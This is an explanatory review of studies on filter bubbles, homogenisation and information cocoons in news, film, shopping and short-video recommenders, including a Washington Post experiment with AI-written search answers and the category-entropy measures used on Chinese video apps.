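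Liu and colleagues looked at the 200 articles that the system ranked highest for each person, before the first article and after the last. Extremeness was the average distance of those articles' ratings from zero, the neutral rating. Diversity measured how evenly the articles were spread over the five political ratings, from 0 if all 200 had the same rating to 1 if each rating had 40. A set split evenly between the most liberal and the most conservative articles would score 2 for extremeness, the maximum, and about 0.43 for diversity. A set of only neutral articles would score zero on both, so a reader who moves to the centre can end up with a very uniform set.

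On average, extremeness fell by 0.20 in the group with sliders and by 0.08 in the control group. But among people whose recommendations had started out fairly or very extreme, it fell by about 0.4 with sliders and hardly changed in the control group. Among people who had started with the mildest articles, it rose by 0.15 with sliders and fell by 0.12 without.

Liu and colleagues suggest that readers may be looking for a "sweet spot" of moderate extremeness. The limit of the scale could also explain part of this pattern. The most liberal third of participants began with an average of −1.9 on a scale that stops at −2, so almost any change, even a careless movement of the slider, would take them towards the centre.

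Diversity fell by 0.17 in the group with sliders and by 0.16 in the control group, so the sliders made no overall difference, and both groups were in a filter bubble if that means narrowing over time. The sliders seemed to help only people who had started with moderately varied articles, whose diversity fell by 0.12, compared with 0.27 in the control group. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first recommendations, which came from the questionnaire, were broader than people wanted. That would fit the early drop on the two news sites.

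Liu and colleagues compared the two groups on four measures, including the share of articles that people voted up, and tested each measure on everyone together and then on three subgroups. Six of these sixteen comparisons were significant at the 5 per cent level, where chance would produce about one, so the sliders probably had some effect. But none of the six meets the Bonferroni threshold of 1.25 per cent that the team also calculated, so no particular difference between the groups is secure, including the differences in extremeness. The overall fall in diversity within each group does meet that threshold.

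Diversity fell almost equally in the two groups, but only one fall might count as a filter bubble under the causal part of the definition. A reader who uses a slider to ask for fewer conservative articles has chosen the narrowing, which the Amsterdam group would call self-selection. In the control group, people only voted on articles, and the software inferred their preferences. It is hard to see why a reader would be in a bubble after thirty votes but not after moving a slider, if the recommendations are the same. The people with sliders also voted, so it is unclear how much of their narrowing was deliberate.

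The control group did not receive more extreme news, although Liu and colleagues had expected it to, based on their own earlier simulations. Zhang, Zhu and Caverlee (2023), in *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation*, had also found that simulated readers quickly received more extreme articles as the recommender learned. An hour with 30 articles is a short test, and the shift might take longer with real people. Real people may also tire of articles that a simulated reader keeps voting up.

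After the last article, Liu and colleagues asked participants whether they had seen a diverse set of political articles, and people in both groups agreed that they had. The researchers then showed each person in the control group a chart of the political ratings of the articles they had read, and asked again. Agreement dropped substantially, which fits Pariser's claim that the bubble is invisible from the inside. The people with sliders came away more confident that they understood how news recommenders work, but they reported enjoying the system less.

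## Simulated users and newspaper readers: breadth within a person and overlap between people

A recommender can change both how varied each person's choices are and how much people's choices resemble one another. A film site might widen every viewer's range while steering them all towards the same fifty films. Researchers call it homogenisation when people's consumption becomes more alike. The MovieLens study could not detect it because it scored each person's films separately.

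To study homogenisation together with the you-loop, researchers have to measure between-person and within-person diversity at the same time.

### A thousand simulated users

Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 users choosing items over 100 rounds. The simulation starts with 10 items and adds 5 each round, ending with 510. Each user consumes one item per round, never the same item twice, for a total of 100.

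Every item has a quality and a genre, and both are numbers. For films, the genre could be a position on a line from quiet drama on the negative side to loud action on the positive side. Each user has a fixed favourite position on the line. An item's value to a user is its quality minus the distance between its genre and that favourite position. For a user whose favourite position is 2, a film of quality 103 at position 6 is worth 103 − 4 = 99, and a film of quality 100 at position 2 is worth 100, so she should pick the lower-quality film.

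She doesn't know these numbers, though, and has only a rough guess at each film's quality and genre. The errors in her guesses are about as large as the real differences between films. The recommender gives her one or two more figures for each film, such as how many people have watched it. She combines the guesses and these figures into a weighted sum and picks the film with the highest total. The weights are the same for all users and come from ten practice worlds, in which the simulation compares the guesses and recommendations with the value users actually got from the films.

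### Two formulas and three users

At the end, Anwar and colleagues calculate two things for each user: the average genre of the 100 items and their variance, which is the average squared distance from that average. A user who has watched one film at −4 and another at −2 has an average of −3 and a variance of 1. Between-person diversity is then the variance of all the users' averages, and within-person diversity is the average of all the users' variances. The two definitions follow from these:

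filter bubble effect = between-person diversity ÷ within-person diversity

homogeneity = 1 ÷ √(between-person diversity² + within-person diversity²)

Suppose three users have average genres of −3, 0 and 3, each with a variance of 1. The average of the averages is 0, so between-person diversity is (9 + 0 + 9) ÷ 3 = 6. The filter bubble effect is 6 ÷ 1 = 6, and homogeneity is 1 ÷ √(36 + 1), or 0.16. The table compares this example with two other outcomes.

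| Users' average genres | Between | Within | Filter bubble effect | Homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, 0, 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.16 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| −6, 0, 6 | 24 | 2 | 12 | 0.04 |

In the row with averages of −1, 0 and 1, the filter bubble effect is a ninth of what it was because the drama lover and the action lover have moved towards the middle, although nobody's range has widened. In the row with averages of −6, 0 and 6, everyone watches a wider range than before, but the effect has doubled because the three have moved so far apart. Someone who worries that people are getting stuck in their own tastes would probably prefer the second outcome, and someone who worries that people no longer have anything in common would probably prefer the first.

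Anwar and colleagues checked the ratio against a more direct measure, the total distance in genre between the items two users had consumed. The two measures ranked the seven recommendation methods in the same order. The ratio can still mislead, because it compares people's averages and not their items. If one man alternates between films at −4 and 4 while another watches only films at 0, both have an average of 0. The filter bubble effect is therefore zero, even though the two have no film in common and one of them watches only one kind. The homogeneity score's weakness is that it depends on the units. If the same genres ran from −100 to 100 instead of −10 to 10, every variance would be a hundred times as large and homogeneity would fall to a hundredth, so the scores are comparable only within one simulation.

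### Which recommendations weakened the effect

Anwar and colleagues ran the simulation 15 times for each of the seven methods. One of these was no recommendation at all, which served as the baseline for the other six:

| Method | What users learn about each item | Between | Within | Filter bubble effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True genre | its exact genre | higher | lower | stronger |
| Perfect recommendation | its exact genre and quality | higher | lower | stronger |
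| True quality | its exact quality | lower | higher | weaker |
| Consumption | how many users have consumed it | much lower | about the same | weaker |
| Similar users | the same count, with more weight on users with similar histories | much lower | about the same | weaker |
| Hybrid | both counts | much lower | about the same | weaker |

The three methods at the bottom are the closest to real recommenders, since they rely on past behaviour. They weakened the filter bubble effect by making people more alike, and hardly changed the average person's range. Most users' favourite positions are near the middle of the line, so items there collect the highest counts. Users take a high count as a sign of quality and choose those items more often, which raises the counts further. People with unusual tastes moved a long way towards the middle. Their range widened somewhat, while the range of people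 with ordinary tastes narrowed, so the average barely changed.

Exact information about genre had the opposite effect, because users who could tell which items matched their taste stuck to them, whether or not they also knew the items' quality. Users with perfect information can best choose what suits them, so a strong filter bubble effect in this simulation is partly a sign that people are getting what they want. Anwar and colleagues don't recommend raising or lowering the effect in general. They say the right level depends on the case, and that a news provider might want readers to share a perspective and also to see a variety of viewpoints.

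They then designed a method for that purpose, which scores each item's popularity against other items of the same genre. An item with 30 viewers stands out in a small genre that averages 10, but one with 400 does not stand out in a genre where 400 is normal. The method therefore steers every user towards the most popular items in each genre. Each user's range widened a great deal, users became more alike, and the filter bubble effect weakened. The recommended items were better, but they suited users less well.

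Another new method favours high-quality items far from the middle of the line. People with ordinary tastes began trying unusual items on both sides, so their ranges widened but their averages did not change. People with unusual tastes kept to those tastes. Between-person and within-person diversity both rose, and the filter bubble effect was stronger than with no recommendation, as it was for the three invented users with averages of −6, 0 and 6. Michiels and colleagues proposed a definition based on one person's range, and under that definition it would be odd to blame this method for a bubble.

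### How Aridor and colleagues arrived at a trade-off

In the simulation by Aridor and colleagues, recommendations weakened filter bubbles but increased homogenisation, so a platform had to accept more of one to get less of the other. They define a filter bubble as a shrinking distance between one item a person consumes and the next. They define homogeneity as the overlap between two people's items, measured with the Jaccard index, which the search audits also used. Their filter bubble therefore depends only on the range of items one person consumes, and differences between people affect only homogeneity.

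If the three invented users move from averages of −3, 0 and 3 to −1, 0 and 1 without any change in their ranges, Anwar and colleagues would say that the filter bubble effect has weakened. Aridor and colleagues would probably see no change in the filter bubble and a rise in homogeneity, since people who choose from the same part of the line are more likely to choose the same items. Anwar and colleagues criticise earlier research for assuming a trade-off between filter bubbles and homogeneity. That seems unfair to Aridor and colleagues, because their trade-off comes from how their simulated users behave, and their two measures don't require it.

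These users choose 20 items, one after another, from 200 arranged in a circle. They don't know how much they will enjoy an item until they try it, but they use each experience to predict how much they will enjoy similar items, as someone who liked a film might expect to like the sequel. Aridor and colleagues illustrate this with four items in a circle, from each of which a user expects a value of 0. She tries one and finds it is worth −0.5. She then lowers her expectations for the two items next to it by half that amount, to −0.25, and for the item opposite by a quarter, to −0.125.

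If she cares only about the expected value, she will cross the circle and try the item opposite. But her experience has also made her more certain about the neighbouring items, whose variance is now 0.75, compared with 0.94 for the one opposite. A sufficiently cautious user will therefore choose a neighbour, because she prefers a predictable mild disappointment to a less certain outcome. A good experience also keeps her in the same area, whether she is cautious or not, so people can narrow without any recommender.

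In this model, the recommender shows all users the part of each item's value that is the same for everybody. Users learn about good items in areas they have not tried, which widens their range, but they all learn about the same items. Overlap between users was lowest without recommendations and highest with them. If liking one item gives users no information about similar items, their range does not narrow even without recommendations, and recommendations do not change it.

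Aridor and colleagues also found that users who consume a narrow range of items are not necessarily unhappy. Among users who had no recommendations and did not mind risk, those with the most varied consumption tended to have enjoyed it least, because they kept switching to different items after being disappointed.

The two simulations differ in their results as well as their terms. In the model by Aridor and colleagues, recommendations widened the range of items each user chose. In the model by Anwar and colleagues, recommendation methods based on past behaviour barely did so. One likely reason is that Anwar and colleagues' simulated users don't learn about similar items from experience and don't avoid risk, so there is less narrowing for a recommender to undo.

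### What a simulation cannot show

A simulation can show that a mechanism is enough to produce a pattern, but not that the mechanism is at work on Netflix or YouTube, or how strong it is there, because simulated users follow rules the researchers set. In the simulation by Anwar and colleagues, every user considers every item they have not yet consumed, and the recommender only adds information. No item can disappear from view as the conservative links did from Pariser's feed, so a literal bubble is impossible. Users' favourite genres never change, which rules out a you-loop that alters a person's taste. Anwar and colleagues also mention that their model has only one platform and no creators who respond to what is popular.

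Small programming choices can matter as much as these large ones. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, tried to reproduce a simulation by Chaney and colleagues, who had concluded that recommenders make people more alike than would an ideal system that always knew users' true preferences. Both teams paired each user with the most similar other user and measured how many items the two had in common. Chaney and colleagues chose the pairs by the recommender's current estimate of people's tastes, which changes during the simulation, while Winecoff and colleagues at first used people's true tastes. Both methods are reasonable, and they differ by one line among hundreds of lines of code. With pairs based on true tastes, two common types of recommender made people less alike than the ideal system did, which reversed the conclusion.

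When researchers measure also matters. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started with real purchases from Amazon and music-listening records from Last.fm, then simulated two more years with eight recommenders. They varied how often users followed recommendations, from never to always. At the end, the Last.fm users who had followed recommendations most had the most varied consumption, while the differences on Amazon were small. But within each group, variety fell steadily over the two years. The two comparisons gave opposite results, as in the MovieLens study.

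Barlacchi and colleagues call the apparent gain in variety illusory, which goes too far. The fall occurred no matter how often users followed recommendations, so it doesn't show that recommendations caused it. Some of it probably comes from their assumption that people who choose for themselves pick 40 per cent of their options from things they have often consumed before. Their measure also records how evenly a person spreads consumption over the items already in their history, so a listener who plays two artists equally often gets the same score as one who plays two hundred equally often.

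The effect on homogenisation also varied with the recommender and the dataset. With three of the eight recommenders, the overlap between Amazon shoppers more than doubled as users went from never to always following recommendations. Among Last.fm listeners, the largest increase was about 15 per cent, and one recommender slightly reduced the overlap.

In a field experiment on Spotify that Holtz (2020) describes in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, personalised podcast recommendations reduced the diversity of the average person's listening by 11.5 per cent but raised the diversity of the whole audience's listening by 6 per cent. Individuals' listening became narrower and more different from one another's. Both changes would strengthen the filter bubble effect as Anwar and colleagues define it, whereas the recommenders based on past behaviour weakened it in their simulation. The results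 may conflict because podcast listeners behave differently from simulated users, or because Spotify's software differs from the three simulated methods.

Even simulators built to imitate real customers are poor at estimating the size of an effect. *UserArena* (2026) compares eight of them with a real experiment in which an online shop tried two ways of ranking products. All eight got the direction of the change in clicks right. Their estimates of its size ranged from 0.4 to 215 per cent of the real figure, and the closest was 71 per cent.

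### AI answers at the Washington Post

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of diversity in an experiment with 37,561 people who used the search box on the Washington Post's website between 1 October and 7 November 2024. The newspaper gave 26,639 of them its ordinary list of results. The other 10,922 got the same kind of list with an AI-written answer above it, which summarised up to five articles and linked to them. Both groups searched the same archive.

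The newspaper designed the experiment and has not disclosed how its software divided the readers. Because the share of readers who got AI answers varied from day to day, Lee and colleagues compared people who had first searched on the same day. The two groups also differed slightly before their first search, but adjusting for those differences barely changed the results. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance.

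They used software to sort the archive into 58 topics and estimate how much of each article was about each topic. An article might be 60 per cent politics and 40 per cent economics. They measured a reader's breadth by the effective number of topics, which accounts for how evenly the reading is spread. A reader who divides his reading equally among four topics scores 4. If 70 per cent of it is about one topic and 10 per cent about each of the other three, he scores about 2.6.

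To measure overlap, they scored pairs of readers from 0 to 1 on how similarly the two spread their reading over the topics. They also took the 14 topics that reached the most readers in the ordinary group and counted how many people in each group had received something mainly about one of them.

| Measure | Ordinary search | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Effective topics per reader, articles and answers | 4.58 | 5.55 |
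| Effective topics per reader, articles only | 4.58 | 4.61 |
| Effective topics for the whole audience, articles and answers | 44.4 | 46.4 |
| Average similarity of two readers, articles and answers | 0.026 | 0.068 |
| Readers reached by a widely read topic, articles and answers | 36.9% | 55.4% |
| Readers reached by a widely read topic, articles only | 36.9% | 35.1% |

Breadth and overlap both rose, and reading across the whole audience became slightly less concentrated. All three changes can happen together. Suppose Ann looks up politics, Ben looks up sport, and each reads one article on their topic. They share no topics and together cover two. If AI answers add some sport and gardening to Ann's reading and some politics and chess to Ben's, each reads more widely, they share two topics, and together they cover four.

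### What counts as reading an answer

The rise in breadth depends on counting the AI answers. Lee and colleagues count each displayed answer as one item consumed, the same as an opened article, and assign it the average topic mix of the articles it cites. An answer based on five articles will usually touch on more topics than a single article. When Lee and colleagues counted only the articles people opened, the difference in breadth between the groups was too small to distinguish from chance.

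Strictly, the AI answers count as exposure, not consumption. The ordinary group's exposure should then include the headlines and summaries in its list of results, which the researchers left out. So the main comparison compares what one group saw and opened with only what the other group opened.

An AI answer may not deserve to count for as much as an article. In the group with AI answers, the answers made up 42 per cent of consumption by Lee and colleagues' measure, but only about 6 per cent of the words. Breadth rose by 0.97 topics when an answer counted the same as an article, and by 0.61 when it counted half as much. A weight based on length would be much lower than half. But a good summary may contain more information per word than an article, and people did seem to read the answers. They spent an average of 167 seconds on search pages, compared with 105 seconds in the ordinary group.

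The rise in overlap is also less straightforward than it looks in the table. The average similarity covers all pairs of readers, and a pair scores zero if either person has no measured reading. In the ordinary group, only 60 per cent of readers had any, because the others opened no article that the software could sort into topics. In the group shown AI answers, 89 per cent had some, because an answer appeared without a click. Both readers therefore had some measured reading in about 36 per cent of pairs in the ordinary group (0.60 × 0.60) and 80 per cent in the AI-answer group (0.89 × 0.89).

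Dividing the average similarities by these shares gives a rough figure for the pairs in which both people had read something. It rises from about 0.07 to 0.09, much less than the averages themselves, which rise from 0.026 to 0.068. Lee and colleagues report that, among these active readers, those with AI answers were more alike if an article could belong to several topics but less alike if each article had only one. The safest conclusion is that AI answers brought widely read topics to many people who would otherwise have opened nothing. It is much less certain that they made active readers more alike.

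The answers also brought people more of the less popular topics. Consumption per reader rose by 69 per cent for the 14 widely read topics and by 95 per cent for the other 44, so the widely read topics fell from 50 to 46 per cent of the total. Readers had more in common in absolute terms, but common topics made up a smaller share of their consumption.

### The same result under each definition

Anwar and colleagues' ratio cannot be calculated for news topics, because topics such as politics and gardening are not positions on a line. But greater breadth within people and more similarity between them point towards a weaker filter bubble effect by Anwar and colleagues' definition. In Aridor and colleagues' terms, the filter bubble weakened and homogenisation increased, which is the trade-off their simulation produced. Whether the increased overlap is good or bad depends on the definition. Lee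 and colleagues, who speak of "common informational ground", clearly regard it as good.

Michiels and colleagues' definition of a filter bubble requires the system to have caused a decrease in range over time. Lee and colleagues assigned readers to the two kinds of search page, which the MovieLens study did not do, so their experiment is better evidence about cause. But they compared two groups over the same weeks and did not test whether anybody's range shrank from week to week. AI answers could have broadened people's reading at first and then allowed it to narrow, as in the simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues.

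The experiment is a poor fit for definitions based on personalisation, such as those used by the Amsterdam group and DuckDuckGo. It compared two search pages, not personalised and unpersonalised results, so it cannot show whether software that uses data about people narrows what they see. Readers also typed their own searches, so the narrow search effect may have influenced the results too.

Lee and colleagues measured topics, not opinions, so their results don't show whether readers are in political bubbles. They point out that people who share a topic need not have seen the same articles, facts or viewpoints. Two readers could both get answers about abortion, one from articles that favour restrictions and the other from articles that oppose them, and the researchers would record perfect overlap. They also warn that summaries may leave out qualifications or hide disagreement. The philosopher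 Nguyen defines a bubble as forming when relevant voices are missing, so a reader could get a wider range of topics and still end up in one.

### One newspaper's archive

All the articles came from the Washington Post, so the experiment could not detect the kind of separation that Flaxman and colleagues measured, in which one person reads the New York Times and another reads Fox News. A reader who learns about six topics instead of five from the same newspaper still depends on its choice of stories and sources. Because everyone searched the same archive, some overlap between readers was also likely whatever the software did.

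An AI service that draws on many publishers might produce either more or less variety than the Post's. It could cover many topics while relying on a handful of outlets, and Lee and colleagues say that future research should measure variety in topics and outlets separately. The people in their study had chosen to search one newspaper's site, which most people looking for news probably don't do. The newspaper identified readers by browser cookie, so someone who switched from a laptop to a phone could count as two people.

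*From Searchable to Non-Searchable* (Counts, 2026) reached a different result when it compared ChatGPT's answers with Google's results. It analysed more than 200,000 real exchanges with ChatGPT and separated questions that a search engine could plausibly answer from those that it could not. On most topics, ChatGPT's answers to searchable questions were less diverse than Google's results. Almost 80 per cent of people's questions were not searchable, however, and these covered a broader range of subjects. Lee and colleagues instead compared the same kind of page with and without an AI answer. Adding an answer to a list can widen what a reader sees even if replacing the list with the answer would narrow it.

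Counts also found that the diversity of the AI's answers predicted how the diversity of people's later questions changed. This resembles Pariser's you-loop, with questions in place of clicks. The finding does not establish that the answers caused the change, since a person losing interest in a subject may both get narrower answers and ask narrower questions.

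## Short-video apps: how finely content is sorted

Lee and colleagues sorted the Washington Post's articles into 58 topics, and a coarser or finer list could have changed how much breadth they found. Short-video apps make this easy to study because they tag each video at several levels. *An Exploratory Study of Information Cocoon on Short-form Video Platform* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese app with more than 320 million daily users at the end of 2021, files a panda clip under "Animals", then "Wild animals", then "Panda". Someone who watches only pandas and someone who watches pandas, dogs, parrots and sharks have both seen just one top-level category, "Animals".

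### Twelve videos and two verdicts

Many researchers measure a feed's variety by its entropy, which reflects how evenly the videos are spread over categories. A category with a share *p* of the videos contributes −*p* × log₂ *p*, and the entropy, in bits, is the sum of these contributions. It is zero if every video belongs to the same category, and log₂ *n* if the videos are divided equally among *n* categories. With eight equally common categories the entropy is 3 bits, because three well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify a random video's category.

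Suppose that in January a woman's feed has four videos each on sport, music and food. Its entropy by category is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Each video is in a different subcategory, since the sport videos show football, tennis, climbing and judo, and the music and food videos are just as varied. Entropy by subcategory is therefore log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits. By June she still gets four videos on each subject, but all the sport is football, all the music is piano and all the food is bread. Entropy by category is still 1.58 bits, but entropy by subcategory has fallen to 1.58 as well. An analyst would therefore find that her feed had narrowed only if they sorted the videos by subcategory.

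The verdicts would be the other way round if her June feed had twelve music videos in twelve different styles:

| Feed | Entropy by category | Entropy by subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| January: three subjects, twelve subcategories | 1.58 | 3.58 |
| June: football, piano and bread | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| June: twelve styles of music | 0 | 3.58 |

Entropy by subcategory always equals entropy by category plus the average entropy inside the categories. In January the sum is 1.58 + 2, where 2 is log₂ 4, the entropy of four equally common kinds of sport. For the football, piano and bread feed it is 1.58 + 0, and for the music feed 0 + 3.58. Researchers who report the two parts separately can tell whether a person has lost whole subjects or variety within them.

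Coverage, a simpler measure, counts the categories that appear at least once and ignores how evenly they appear. A feed with ten football videos, one piano video and one bread video still covers three categories, though its entropy by category is only 0.82 bits. Coverage also tends to rise with the number of videos, so the feeds of people who watch less look narrower.

### The deep filter bubble

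Sukiennik, Gao and Li (2024), in *Uncovering the Deep Filter Bubble*, looked for the kind of change that produced the football, piano and bread feed. They define a deep filter bubble as exposure to narrow content within a person's broad interests, for example when someone's sport videos narrow from many sports to football and then to a single team. They thought short-video apps might be especially prone to bubbles because users mostly swipe to the next clip. The software learns from reactions to videos it chose, so it may detect only some of a person's interests.

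Sukiennik and colleagues studied 400,000 people who joined a leading Chinese short-video app on the same day, and 400 million of their views over the following year. The app sorted its videos into 58 top-level categories, 326 at the second level and just over 500 at the third. The researchers left out videos that people skipped immediately, so although they write about exposure, their records are closer to consumption. For each week and each level, they divided the number of categories a user saw by the number available.

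Despite the name "deep filter bubble", people's viewing narrowed most at the broadest level. Coverage of the top-level categories clearly fell towards the end of the year, but Sukiennik and colleagues found no bubble forming at the second level and only a minimal one at the third. They imagine a new user who likes games, films and music. By the end of the year the app has detected that she prefers games, but it shows her four or five genres of game, and the particular games are as varied as ever. Her feed resembles the one with twelve styles of music. Coverage across all levels also changed little, staying between roughly 11 and 13 per cent throughout the year.

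A typical user saw about a fifth of the top-level categories but less than a tenth of those at each finer level. Sukiennik and colleagues attribute the difference to the category tree, because someone who never sees a sport video cannot see any of the subcategories of sport. The number of videos also matters, because 50 videos could cover 50 of the 58 top-level categories but at most a tenth of the 500 or so at the third level.

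Coverage is lower at the finer levels, as it probably would be on any platform with a category tree, but this is easy to mistake for a deepening bubble. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites the study as finding that the filter bubble gets stronger as the classification becomes more detailed, which is true only in the sense that coverage is lower.

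Sukiennik and colleagues also counted how many users were in a bubble each week. They counted a user as in a bubble at a given level if that user saw fewer categories than the median user that week. This compares users with one another, not with their own past. Suppose five users see 4, 6, 10, 12 and 14 categories one week and half as many the next. Two of the five are below the median in both weeks, although everyone's range has halved. Under this rule, no more than half of users can ever be in a bubble, and the proportion changes only with the number who tie with the median user. The finding that the overall proportion stayed largely constant is therefore weak evidence about whether feeds narrowed. The fall in top-level coverage is better evidence because it does not depend on the rule.

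Sukiennik and colleagues applied the same rule separately to explicit responses, such as liking or sharing a video or following its maker, and to watching more than half of a video. When they used explicit responses, the proportion of users in a bubble fell for three months and then rose above its starting level. When they used watching, it fell until almost the end of the year. They suspect that the app gives too much weight to likes and follows, but they did not observe how it used either kind of response.

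### Information cocoons

Chinese researchers often use the term "information cocoon", which Cass Sunstein coined. Li and colleagues apply it to people who are stuck in homogeneous content for any reason, and reserve "filter bubble" for narrowing by an algorithm. A man who chooses to follow only chess channels would be in a cocoon but not in a filter bubble. Cocoons are easier to demonstrate because researchers don't have to find out what caused the narrowness.

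Li and colleagues, some of whom worked for Kuaishou, followed about 570,000 people who joined the app on 1 January 2021. The variety of what the app showed them, and of what they watched, rose for about two months and then fell. Comparing December with March would therefore show more narrowing than comparing December with January.

Coverage fell more clearly than entropy, which stayed stable among the most active users. Li and colleagues calculated coverage from the finest categories and entropy from the top-level ones, so the result looks like a deep bubble, in which people keep their range of subjects but lose variety within them. Sukiennik and colleagues, including two from the earlier study, found nearly the reverse. The findings may differ because of the measures, since coverage also falls when people watch fewer videos.

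The Kuaishou data give only limited support to the idea that software causes cocoons. People watched a narrower range of videos than the app showed them. Li and colleagues used the share of recommended videos that people watched to measure how accurately the app predicted their tastes. This share had almost no correlation with variety (−0.05). People who followed a wider range of creators watched a somewhat wider range of videos (0.17). These correlations do not establish causation in either direction.

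In a 2023 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Jinghua Piao, Yong Li and colleagues tried to explain how cocoons form. Tsinghua University's *How do we get stuck in dead ends on online information platforms?* describes their data as more than 500 million records from video content and Microsoft News. They then built a mathematical model of the loop between people and recommenders. Recommenders push people towards a cocoon by matching them with content similar to what they have already seen and by reinforcing whatever gets a positive response. Diversity survives better when people also give negative feedback, such as a thumbs-down, and when they explore at random.

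The model has three states, which Piao and colleagues call diversification, partial information cocoons and deep information cocoons. The system moves between them through critical transitions, in which a small change in one of the forces can shift it from one state to another. If real platforms behave this way, a slightly stronger response to thumbs-down clicks could have a large effect near a transition and very little elsewhere.

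The evidence that cocoons are common is weaker than the model might suggest. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua team reaches milestone in complex socio-technical system* reports that entropy fell to some degree over a year for more than 57 per cent of active users. But if each person's entropy had drifted up or down at random, it would have fallen for about half of them. *Understanding the Dynamics of Information Cocoons on Social Media Platforms* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines a cocoon as a loss of diversity, measured by entropy, and reports that 55.7 per cent of 118,386 new users fell into one within a year. How alarming either figure is depends on how much entropy people lost. The paper also separates "selection cocoons", which users create by their choices, from "recommendation cocoons", which algorithms create, and concludes that self-selection played the larger part.

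Researchers also disagree about who is most at risk. Sukiennik and colleagues found lower coverage among younger people and, less clearly, among people outside China's biggest and richest cities. Men had lower coverage than women at the top and third levels, yet the article recommends that platforms protect women. Wang and colleagues list young adults, women, people with high incomes and residents of the biggest cities as at risk. Li and colleagues adjusted entropy for the number of categories each person watched, so that heavy users would not automatically appear to have more varied viewing. After this adjustment, gender, age, city and phone price together explained only about 1 per cent of the differences between people. Some of the gaps in raw coverage may therefore reflect how much time different groups spend on the app.

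### Narrowing inside a recommender's own codes

People or software can sort videos into categories that anyone can read, but some newer recommenders also create their own categories. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied systems that give each item a short sequence of codes, like an address that runs from city to street to house number. Older recommenders score items, while these systems generate a sequence one code at a time and recommend the item it belongs to.

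Yang and colleagues simulated about 4,900 buyers of office products and 19,400 buyers of toys, starting from real Amazon records. In each of 15 rounds, a language model played the customer and chose one of five recommended products. The researchers then retrained the recommender on everyone's choices. They compared two generative recommenders, TIGER and OneRec, with two older ones.

Variety, measured by the shop's own categories, fell in most cases, but generally more slowly with the generative recommenders. Customers also stayed more different from one another with the generative recommenders. At the end, two customers' lists of office products overlapped by an average of 22 and 14 per cent with the older recommenders, and 11 and 6 per cent with the generative ones.

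The result for TIGER is different when measured by its codes. With office products, the entropy of its first and coarsest code fell by 54 per cent, that of the middle code by 40 per cent and that of the finest by 13 per cent. The ten most common first codes accounted for 27 per cent of its recommendations at the start and 87 per cent at the end. Yang and colleagues conclude that narrowing concentrates in the coarse codes, but the pattern is much fainter in OneRec, where the three falls were 18, 19 and 13 per cent. They cite the deep filter bubble study by Sukiennik and colleagues as showing that variety in broad categories can hide narrowing in fine ones. Their TIGER result is closer to what that study measured, which was more narrowing at the broad level than at the fine one.

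Customers never see these codes, which need not match any category a person would recognise. A shopper might still be shown pens, folders and staplers while the software picks them from a shrinking range of codes. This narrowing matters to the shopper only if it eventually changes what appears on screen, though a company could use it as an early warning. Yang and colleagues caution that they did not check their simulated buyers against real ones and ran each configuration only once. They also studied shop goods, so short-video apps that use such codes may behave differently.

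### Can a user get out?

Feng and colleagues argue that a fall in variety is a poor measure of a bubble, because the person's taste may have caused it. They consider a bubble more severe if someone tries to escape it and still does not see diverse content. They simulated the same 200 users twice, with a language model playing each one. In one run the users deliberately tried things outside their taste, and in the other they relied on the recommender. The "bubble escape potential" is the number of categories in the explorers' recommendations divided by the number in the passive users', averaged over eight rounds. A score of 1 means exploring made no difference.

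The score measures how strongly a feed responds to a person, not how narrow it is. It is 1.5 if explorers get 12 categories and passive users get 8, and also if they get 3 and 2. A recommender that shows everybody 20 categories scores 1, which would count as the worst possible bubble.

With film and book data, the more accurate recommenders had lower scores, which Feng and colleagues call a dilemma between accuracy and escape. Replacing up to 30 per cent of the recommendations with random items lowered the score slightly instead of raising it. Purely random recommendations don't depend on what people do, so they should score 1, but Feng and colleagues report 1.35, which casts doubt on the measure. This is probably because they set the explorers' activity to the highest level and the passive users' to the lowest. Explorers would then have looked at more pages of recommendations, and so at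 more categories.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaAct*, tried a version of the idea on the live apps Bilibili, Kuaishou and Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. They recorded two people watching 1,719 videos and trained a model to imitate how long each would watch a clip. After 800 videos on new Bilibili accounts, the number of categories in a run of 50 videos had fallen by 20 per cent for one imitation and 40 per cent for the other.

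To test whether a user could escape a filter bubble, Zhao and colleagues had each imitation watch 400 videos in its usual way and then 400 with its habits reversed, lingering on clips it would normally have skipped. They compared the mix of categories in the two phases on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). One imitation scored between 0.27 and 0.34 on all three apps. The other scored 0.27 on Bilibili and 0.24 on Kuaishou, but only 0.11 on Douyin. On Bilibili, comedy fell from 17.5 to 6.25 per cent of the first imitation's feed, and music largely took its place.

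Two people are too few to rank the apps. The scores also lack a baseline, since the feed of a user who kept the same habits would also have changed somewhat over 400 videos. Zhao and colleagues kept the name "bubble escape potential" but used it for whether users get different categories, whereas Feng and colleagues used it for whether users get more categories. A feed that switched from only comedy to only music would get a perfect score under Zhao and colleagues' definition.

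### Which level matters for which harm

Top-level categories matter most if the worry is that people stop discovering new subjects. Pariser's example was a cookery enthusiast who never comes across a book on metallurgy, and counting the cuisines that person sees would not detect the loss. The top-level narrowing that Sukiennik and colleagues found is therefore closer to Pariser's concern than a true deep bubble would have been. Fine categories matter more when the danger lies within a subject, because a feed that moves from running, yoga and swimming to extreme fasting may stay under "fitness" throughout.

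Like the Washington Post's topics, none of these levels can detect political one-sidedness. Twelve videos on twelve policy areas, all made by supporters of one party, would still have an entropy of 3.58 bits by subcategory.

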